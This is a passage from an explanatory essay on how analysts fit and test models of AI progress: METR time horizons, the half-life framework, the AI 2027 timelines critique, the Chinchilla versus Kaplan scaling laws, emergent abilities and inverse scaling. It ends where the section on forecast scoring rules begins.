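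A theorem in the paper covers a simplified version of the model, a plain product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. At any time, the product's exponential growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of sigmoids that have not yet levelled off. With three sigmoids, growth starts at three times the rate of a single sigmoid, falls to twice that rate, then to the single rate, and then stops. The growth rate in this version can only fall, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

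Someone could now explain Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by adding a third sigmoid. Ge and colleagues say that exponential progress needs new breakthroughs to continue, which may well be true. But if people recognise a breakthrough only because progress continued, no horizon could count against the framework. The framework would be much easier to test if its supporters named the next breakthrough, and said how much it should add to the horizon, before METR tested the models that use it.

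### Cross-validation

Cross-validation checks for overfitting without a formula that penalizes complexity. The analyst hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores its predictions of the hidden part, and repeats this until every part has been hidden once.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) divided METR's 228 tasks into five parts and tested how well two methods predicted hidden results for 26 AI systems. METR's standard method fits each system's success curve with its own slope. A simpler version with one slope for all 26 systems predicted the hidden results better on 11 of 12 measures, so most of the separate slopes were probably fitted to noise.

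METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian then made the model more complicated by letting that line bend in the same way for every system, and the predictions improved again. Earlier work for METR had tried a separate curve for each system, which did not beat the version with one shared slope. A single curve estimated from all the data can therefore be worth adding even when 26 separate curves are not.

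Below the bend they found, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems, and above it difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Explaining a tenfold jump therefore requires first checking where on the scale it happened.

However, the fitting did not use release dates. The cross-validation tested how well the curves predict success on a task of a given length, and Nguyen and Fithian write that they do not challenge the exponential growth over time. A reader who hears that a time-horizon model "passed cross-validation" needs to know which data the analyst held out.

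*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* includes dates and scores four growth curves by a method that approximates hiding one result at a time. The scores differ by at most about six points. The exponential curve predicts that AI will reach a horizon of one month of human work in September 2028 on average, and a curve with steadily accelerating growth predicts November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, they predict July 2032 and December 2029. Another of the four curves, which levels off, almost never reaches one month.

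The scores are so close because hiding a single result leaves in the data almost everything else about that AI system, along with results from systems released around the same time. All four curves can estimate the hidden result from that data. A test of a forecast has to hide the most recent systems entirely. For METR's data, such a test would compare the curves on two or three systems whose horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so even this test would be weak.

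People also extrapolate from one kind of task to another. METR notes that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even a curve carefully validated on software tasks may be badly wrong for office work.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered an explanation with very little freedom to overfit. METR's curve has two constants for each AI system. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

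P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life and the only constant needed for each agent. The suggested mechanism is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. This would explain why an agent that can do eight hours of work cannot simply do it twice to complete a 16-hour task. If it has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

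The framework also implies time horizons at other success rates. Success falls to 80% when t/h equals ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which Ord's half-life framework implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. A comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives METR's figure for what is apparently the same model as 42 minutes, still less than half of what the framework implies. Ord deserves some credit for proposing a framework that could fail so clearly.

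Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used the Weibull curve, a more general curve with an extra constant, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, but if k is below 1 it falls, so an agent that has survived the beginning is less likely to fail later. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

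Ord knew that an extra constant always improves the fit, so the better fit alone did not persuade him. The estimates of k did, because they were significantly below 1 for every model. That is a sensible reason, since noise would have put some of them above 1.

The revision still did not solve the problem of Opus 4.5. Under the Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 0.322 to the power 1/k. With k at 0.6, the ratio is 0.15, which gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Ord had expected a lower, more human-like k for this model and was puzzled when its estimated k was similar to those of other models. He thought noise might be the cause.

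More importantly, a declining curve does not show that the rate of failure declines within tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its rate of failure is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 41% of four-hour tasks. With a single half-life, it would succeed on 17% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 29%, because almost all its successes on long tasks are on the easier kind. An analyst who fits one curve to all the tasks would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works on a task.

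Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's success curve for an agent is shallow enough that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks could have produced it exactly, whether the failure rate stays constant or rises during each task. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.09. More tasks and more precise horizons would not distinguish between these mechanisms, because they all imply the same curve.

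Zhao found some of the missing information in repeated attempts at the same task. If the rate of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, so the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the rate falls during a task, the two curves should be at least one doubling apart. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, they were less than one doubling apart, which suggests that the rate of failure rises as a task goes on.

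This result is itself provisional. It assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short task continued, which nobody can check without seeing the same task at several lengths. On METR's revised data, the result depends on how the human times were obtained. Zhao also points out that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Still, in a year and a half, analysts have read METR's data as showing constant, falling and possibly rising rates of failure. The half-life may still describe individual tasks, but only if supporters allow a different one for each task. They would then have to give up the ratio of 0.322, which was the part that made the framework easy to test.

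### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its authors supported it with a model of when AI will code better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. One version of the model extends METR's 80% horizon. The authors gave 45% of the weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

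The horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. If T is the length of the first doubling and α the reduction, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. After that the horizon is infinite.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, notes that the starting horizon does not appear in this result. A Reddit user had set it to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The formula shows why. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which fill 44 of the 45 months, and all the remaining doublings fit into the last month. The starting horizon, which METR had measured, therefore had little influence on when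 the curve reached infinity.

The most important parameter was α, the size of the reduction, which nobody had measured. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if the reduction is 5%, after 45 months if it is 10%, and after 30 months if it is 15%. The original model fixed α at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty. But the caption of a graph that the authors circulated gave 15%, and titotal established that the model had not produced the graph's curve.

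*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers that the test with 15 nanoseconds changed the starting horizon but should have changed the doubling time too. It argues that a doubling becomes easier because the AI is more capable, not because the date is later, so a system that starts at 15 nanoseconds should also start with much longer doublings. This is a good reply, because the odd behaviour came from combining a new starting horizon with the old doubling time. If the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, and each earlier doubling took correspondingly longer, getting there from 15 nanoseconds would take about 160 years.

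However, the reply does not justify the 10%. The authors support faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes carry over from one long task to another. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern the eventual shape of the curve and don't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or how strong it was. The authors say they remain highly uncertain about the formula, and that by their own intuitions it is too aggressive at short horizons.

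The historical data could not have shown which formula was right. Titotal fitted the authors' formula and another faster-than-exponential curve, each with three constants, to METR's 11 data points. Both match the data almost perfectly, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agree with this part of the critique and write that it would have suited their own blog.

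A second version of their model started from RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that METR also built. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores after choosing its ceiling themselves. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the best fit put the benchmark almost at its maximum already, which he did not believe either. As with Ge and colleagues' curve, data from the early part of a sigmoid can't reliably show where it will level off. Instead of the fit, the simulations used a range of dates that each forecaster had chosen. One forecaster told titotal that the fit had "informed" these ranges.

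Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched METR's earlier horizons poorly. The authors traced much of this to a programming error. With the error fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve matched the past much better. They had not checked the fit to past results before publication and say they got lucky. Since they had not tuned the curve to those results, the match is a retrodiction and counts slightly in the curve's favour. This correction and others, some prompted by another critic, moved one author's median date for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029.

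### Choices that no penalty counts

An analyst also has to decide where the data begin. In *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubles about every seven months if the trend begins in 2019, every four months if it begins in 2024, and every three months if it includes only models from 2025. Over a year, these rates multiply a horizon by about 3, 8 and 16. A longer series is less sensitive to noise, but a shorter one is more relevant if developers have changed how they train models.

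The choice of success rate matters too. One commenter on that post sees stagnation in the 80% horizons after GPT-4, then rapid growth up to o3, then a return to the earlier slope. When Opus 4.6 came out to great excitement over its 50% horizon, another commenter noted that its 80% horizon was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Someone who had looked only at 80% horizons might have seen nothing to explain.

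*AI 2027* left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its graph because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. The *AI 2027* reply adds that the shortest tasks come from a different dataset and seem different in kind. That is a fair reason to give the early models less weight. But titotal found that the curve looks worse when they are included, and readers can't tell from the graph whether *AI 2027* would still have left them out if they had improved the fit.

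Three start dates, two success rates, two versions of METR's tasks and four curve shapes allow 48 possible analyses. These overlap a great deal, so they give fewer than 48 independent chances to find a pattern. Still, if an analyst tries a few and publishes the one that makes most sense, Akaike's criterion does not penalise that selection, because k counts only the constants in the final curve. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because the analyst may have a good reason for every step.

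Readers can sometimes partly correct for this overfitting by running the other analyses themselves, as titotal did. The analyst can prevent it by publishing the start date, success rate and formula before METR scores the next model.

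## What became of earlier explanations of scaling surprises?

METR's time horizons are so recent that only a few new measurements are available to test explanations of them. Older surprises have had years of follow-up. In one of the best-documented cases, a company paid for a very large training run to test its own explanation.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

A developer planning a training run has to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Developers count data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

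C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can learn from only half as many tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

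A DeepMind team then reported that these models were far too large for their budgets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated in three ways how to divide a budget. One way was to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

which splits the excess loss above the floor E into a part due to limited size and a part due to limited data. On a fixed budget, enlarging the model shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, and it follows that the best size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). The three methods put a between 0.46 and 0.50. At 0.50, ten times the compute should pay for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

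The three methods implied that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, although Kaplan and colleagues' findings implied that training such a model would be a poor use of the compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse on only 4 of the 57 subjects. It also did worse on only 4 of the 62 tasks in another collection.

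This prediction deserves a lot of credit. Hoffmann and colleagues made it before the result was known, so nobody could have tuned the formula to Chinchilla's scores, and the established framework implied the opposite. The two models also differed in some other ways, including a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

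### An error that the test could not reveal

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found that the published formula was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the formula without five outliers. The published constants fitted the data badly. At Chinchilla's scale they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

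One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them. The smaller values made it stop before it reached the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the problem worse. With corrected constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

The test didn't reveal the error because a model that followed the faulty recommendation would probably have beaten Gopher too. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be 0.157 above the floor, with 0.081 due to limited size and 0.075 to limited data. Gopher's should be 0.182 above it, mostly because of limited data. The faulty fit had recommended about 40 billion parameters for this budget. With Chinchilla's compute, a model of that size should have a loss 0.160 above the floor, slightly worse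 than Chinchilla's and still clearly better than Gopher's. The result was therefore strong evidence for training smaller models on more data, but weak evidence about the exact ratio of data to parameters.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was different

Hoffmann and colleagues also attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had made training on less data look worse than it was and so contributed to the wrong exponent. They showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best model size.

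Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the procedure step by step, using more than 900 training runs in all. The table gives *a*, the exponent for the best model size, on two collections of web text.

| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
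| Kaplan's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute in a model's last layer, which is a small share of the total in large models but most of it in very small ones. Their warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was also too long for small models, some of which would ideally have finished training before it ended. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed made little difference. In the last row, Porian and colleagues got close to 0.50 without lowering the learning rate.

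Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also rejected that explanation. They attributed most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form the table that turns each token into numbers, and they make up a large part of a small model. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embeddings and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan had used. The simulated exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

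The two papers weigh the causes of the disagreement differently, partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the better-known 0.73 already included a correction for batch size (how much text a model processes between adjustments). Both papers came after the disagreement, so their explanations could easily have been fitted to it. But each changed specific choices and measured the effect, rather than just naming a plausible cause. Pearce and Song's simulation also shows that Chinchilla's formula gives something close to Kaplan's result when Kaplan's choices are used. A framework deserves extra credit if it explains why a competing one got a different answer, particularly when the explanation needs no new adjustable constant.

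### Chinchilla in 2025 and 2026

Chinchilla's main recommendation, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's reported model sizes disagreed with a standard formula by up to 15.2%. When they refitted the law with three versions of the sizes, the best ratio stayed near 20. Adding a constant to every size changed the result more, because a constant distorts small models much more than large ones. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count causes a similar distortion, which fits Pearce and Song's account.

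The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's data with a more restricted formula and got a ratio of 36. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Running a model also takes compute, and a smaller model needs less of it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens with a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on 367 billion. The two should reach the same loss, but if users then process 200 billion tokens, the smaller model takes 2.6% less compute in total. Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason, so a high ratio in a new model is not evidence against Chinchilla's law.

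Soon after the law appeared, the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* used it to predict that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). The forecast is hard to check because the leading companies have stopped publishing their models' sizes.

Researchers have continued to find problems with the fitting. One of DeepMind's methods fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size at each budget, and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off even when the data contain no noise. Sampling mostly sizes that are too large or too small adds to the error. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied this method to the data Meta had published for Llama 3. The resulting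 estimate of the best number of tokens was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the whole formula. The mistake would waste 6.5% of the largest Llama 3 model's budget, or about $1.4 million.

A 60% error in the amount of data does so little harm because loss barely changes near the best division. Forecasts of the loss itself are much more sensitive to the choice of fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those found by the standard program, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in one data set and 146 in another. Some of that spread arose because the standard program missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest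 possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 75.

If a large new model's loss differs from the value extrapolated from small models, the formula behind the extrapolation may still be right. Another set of constants that fit the small models' data equally well might have predicted the new loss correctly. A reader should ask for the whole range of such fits before looking for a new framework.

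### Emergent abilities

A scaling law for loss doesn't predict when a model will be able to add or translate. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases where such abilities seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no short arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose steeply at 13 billion parameters.

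The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the evaluator gives no credit for partly correct answers, the expected score is p^10. Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

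| Compute | Correct per token | Correct ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

The fastest improvement per token came between the first and second models, but on a test with 100 questions both would most likely score zero. The third would score about 11 and the fourth about 35, so an observer might conclude that a new ability had appeared between the second and the third.

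Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further by deriving consequences and testing them on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family:

- If evaluators count how many tokens are wrong, the same outputs should improve smoothly with size.
- If they use a much larger test, small models should turn out to score slightly above zero.
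- If they ask for longer answers, accuracy should fall roughly geometrically with length.

All three predictions held. The team also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer and a score for multiple-choice questions. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score. Most of this evidence played no part in suggesting the explanation, so it supports the explanation much more strongly than the original jumps alone would have.

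This explanation still has limits. The jump in correct answers is real even if improvement per token is smooth, and it matters to someone who needs a whole program to work or a sum to be correct. The jump can also be hard to forecast. A forecaster who expects per-token accuracy, p, to be 90% when it turns out to be 95% will predict a score of 35% and see 60%. The formula p^10 also assumes that errors are independent, but in a real calculation an early mistake often makes later steps wrong.

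Another reason Wei and colleagues doubted that exact matching fully explained the jumps they reported was that some occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer returned to this kind of test with a larger group that included Schoelkopf. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how evaluators get from a model's probabilities to its accuracy.

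As compute grows, the probability that a model gives to the right answer usually rises quite predictably. But a multiple-choice evaluator compares only the probabilities of the listed options, and marks the model correct if the right option has the highest. For example, a small model might give the right option 2% and the strongest wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, but it scores zero on this question and the small model scores one.

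On one science benchmark, compute correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the log-probability of the right answer for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer's probability was measured relative to only the listed options, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure that rewards confidence in the right option, did not restore the correlation. This corrects the simplest form of the 2023 explanation, because a smoother score alone doesn't make results predictable. Predicting them also requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

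In a 2025 revision, the team suggests that scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible, but does not claim a complete forecasting method. It also cites researchers who get clearer trends by averaging over dozens of benchmarks, and others who can predict performance only after loss has fallen below a threshold. Scoring rules explain many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected, but a jump in a new model may have another cause. An evaluator can quickly check whether the scoring rule is responsible by rescoring the same outputs with partial credit.

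### Inverse scaling

The opposite surprise is that larger models do worse on some tasks. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, in 2022 and 2023, and described eleven winners in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023). In one winner, called hindsight neglect, the model reads about people who took bets and must judge whether each decision was right given what the person knew. In all the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with someone who had a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10, took the bet and lost. Taking the bet was the right decision, but larger models more often judged it by the outcome.

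McKenzie and colleagues put the tasks into four groups by likely cause:

- The model repeats a text it has memorized instead of following the instruction.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- It solves an easier task that resembles the real one.
- The worked examples suggest a wrong rule, as in hindsight neglect.

These explanations are plausible, but contestants had searched for tasks with this trend, and the team chose the causes after seeing the results. None of the explanations implied how long the decline would last.

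In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance kept falling as models grew on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then rose again. They suggested that medium-sized models are just capable enough to notice and solve the easier, distracting task, while the largest can ignore it and solve the real one. OpenAI then reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model answered almost all the hindsight-neglect questions correctly.

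Anyone who had extended the original trend on hindsight neglect would have been badly wrong. The distraction account fits the reversal, but by then it could fit nearly any curve, because its supporters could attribute falling scores to distraction and rising scores to models overcoming it. To test the account, a supporter would have to predict how large a model needs to be to overcome a particular distraction. An easier test is to remove the distraction and see whether the dip disappears in medium-sized models, as it should if the account is right.

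The same report contains a much more successful forecast. OpenAI trained smaller models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI very closely predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than a pass-or-fail score, and left out the 15 hardest problems. These forecasts were fairly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

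The loss forecast worked because OpenAI had a stable relationship in the same quantity over a wide range of compute. For hindsight neglect, people had only a few model sizes and a percentage score that depended on which of two tasks the model was solving. However, OpenAI published the loss forecast only after the result was known, so outsiders have to trust its account. An accurate extrapolation is also evidence that the curve is regular, but it doesn't identify the cause, since every theory that yields a power law with a floor would have allowed the same forecast.

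In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues reported a newer kind of inverse scaling, in which reasoning models become less accurate on some tasks as they reason for longer. Claude models, for instance, became more distracted by irrelevant details. The researchers designed the tasks to show this effect, so their results establish that more reasoning can hurt accuracy, but not that it usually does. The history of the older tasks is a good reason not to assume that the decline will continue in later models.

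### Rival theories of the power law

One explanation for why loss follows a power law is the Quantization Model, in which a model learns common skills before rare ones.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived the same law from geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). Suppose the data vary in only d independent directions, and a model with N parameters divides this space into about N small regions and draws a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). The approximation error shrinks as the square of the width, and the excess loss as the square of the error, so the excess loss falls as N^(−4/d).

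In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore start from a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A model represents many more features of text than its width, so the features' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Random directions in a space of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If interference between features causes most of the excess loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m, and they measured an exponent of about 0.9 in families of public models. When depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters is proportional to m³, so an exponent of 1 for width corresponds to 1/3 for the number of parameters.

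New derivations of the scaling law keep appearing. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a very simple language model that predicts each token from only the previous one. The paper again derives the familiar form of the law, this time from the model's limited width and the fact that a few words are very common while most are rare. Its formulas closely match experiments on two collections of text.

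All these theories yield the power law, so comparing them requires a quantity on which they differ, and Chinchilla's data contain one.

In the skills account, if the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size, an exponent of α for size implies α/(1 + α) for data. Putting this β into the formula for dividing a budget gives

a = β/(α + β) = 1/(2 + α)

With α at 0.348, the value in the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a should be about 0.43. The geometric account instead gives 0.50 under similar assumptions for model width and data. More examples fill the same d-dimensional space more densely, so the argument about widths also applies to data and gives the same exponent, making α equal to β.

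The corrected fit gives a = 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.02, which is less than one standard error from 0.50 but more than four from 0.43. DeepMind's other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, and Porian and colleagues obtained 0.50 and 0.52 with tuned optimizers. Czech and colleagues also note that when the two exponents differ in text data, β is typically larger, whereas the skills account implies that β is always smaller.

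So the simple version of the skills account fails this test. Its supporters could reply that the number of skills need not be proportional to model size. If it grows as N^c, the exponent for size becomes cα, and c near 0.6 reproduces both exponents in the corrected fit. Larger models may indeed use more parameters for each skill, as this implies. But supporters would have chosen c to fit the result it is meant to explain, and the account would no longer connect the two exponents. The account would become more credible if someone measured c independently, for instance by counting the skills in models of different sizes.

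DeepMind's faulty fit would have made this comparison misleading. The skills account requires a β of about 0.25, and the faulty fit gave 0.285, so the account would have looked much more accurate than it does with the corrected β of 0.366. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that theorists had taken an interest in the published constants, and they could easily have counted an error in a fitting program as support for a theory about how models learn.

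The geometric account passes the test on text but fits some other data less well. Czech and colleagues list a model of images and text whose β is 1.9 times its α, which makes a about 0.66. This model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it may not be a fair comparison, but a model of speech and text also has a β about 1.6 times its α. The account also needs an independent estimate of d. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for size implies 53 dimensions, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies about 11. Both teams studied English text, so much of that difference probably comes from how they counted parameters and whether they included a floor. Sharma and Kaplan did confirm their formula in small artificial networks whose dimension they could control.

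The superposition explanation has less room for adjustment, because it implies an exponent near 1/3 for model size whatever the data. The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 is within one standard error of that. *Neural Scaling Universality* assumes that the exponents for size and data are both 1/3, so excess loss falls as C^(−1/6) when developers divide compute optimally between the two. With this exponent fixed in advance, the curve fits Chinchilla's best losses almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fit covers only seven points on a smooth curve, two constants were still free, and the exponent of 0.178 implied by the corrected Chinchilla fit would do almost as well.

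A fixed exponent would be hard to reconcile with the theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026). The paper calculates the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the preceding text gets longer.

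A rough argument shows why two statistics of text might be enough to predict how loss falls with data. In D tokens of text, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D. If true correlations fall as n^(−c) at distance n, a model can detect them only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)). If the excess loss from using just the last n tokens falls as n^(−g), the excess falls with data as D^(−g/(2c)). A researcher can measure c and g by counting tokens, before training any model.

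Cagnetta and colleagues trained two kinds of model on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and report that their theory's predictions closely matched the measured exponents without any adjustable constants. They also write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on natural text. If their result holds for other texts, it will be better evidence for a mechanism than another derivation of the power law, because the measured exponents could easily have differed from the predictions. However, the theory doesn't cover model size, so it can't yet replace the superposition account or explain why the exponents for model size and data are so close in Chinchilla's data.

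## What does the forecasting track record show?

Researchers could repeat small training runs to find out why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differed, but they can't rerun a year such as 2025 to test a framework about the pace of AI progress. They have to judge such a framework mostly by the accuracy of its forecasts. People have published dated, numerical forecasts of AI results since at least 2021, and the dates for many of them have now passed.

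### Two scoring rules

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 80% is neither simply right if it happens nor simply wrong if it doesn't. The Brier score measures how far off she was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

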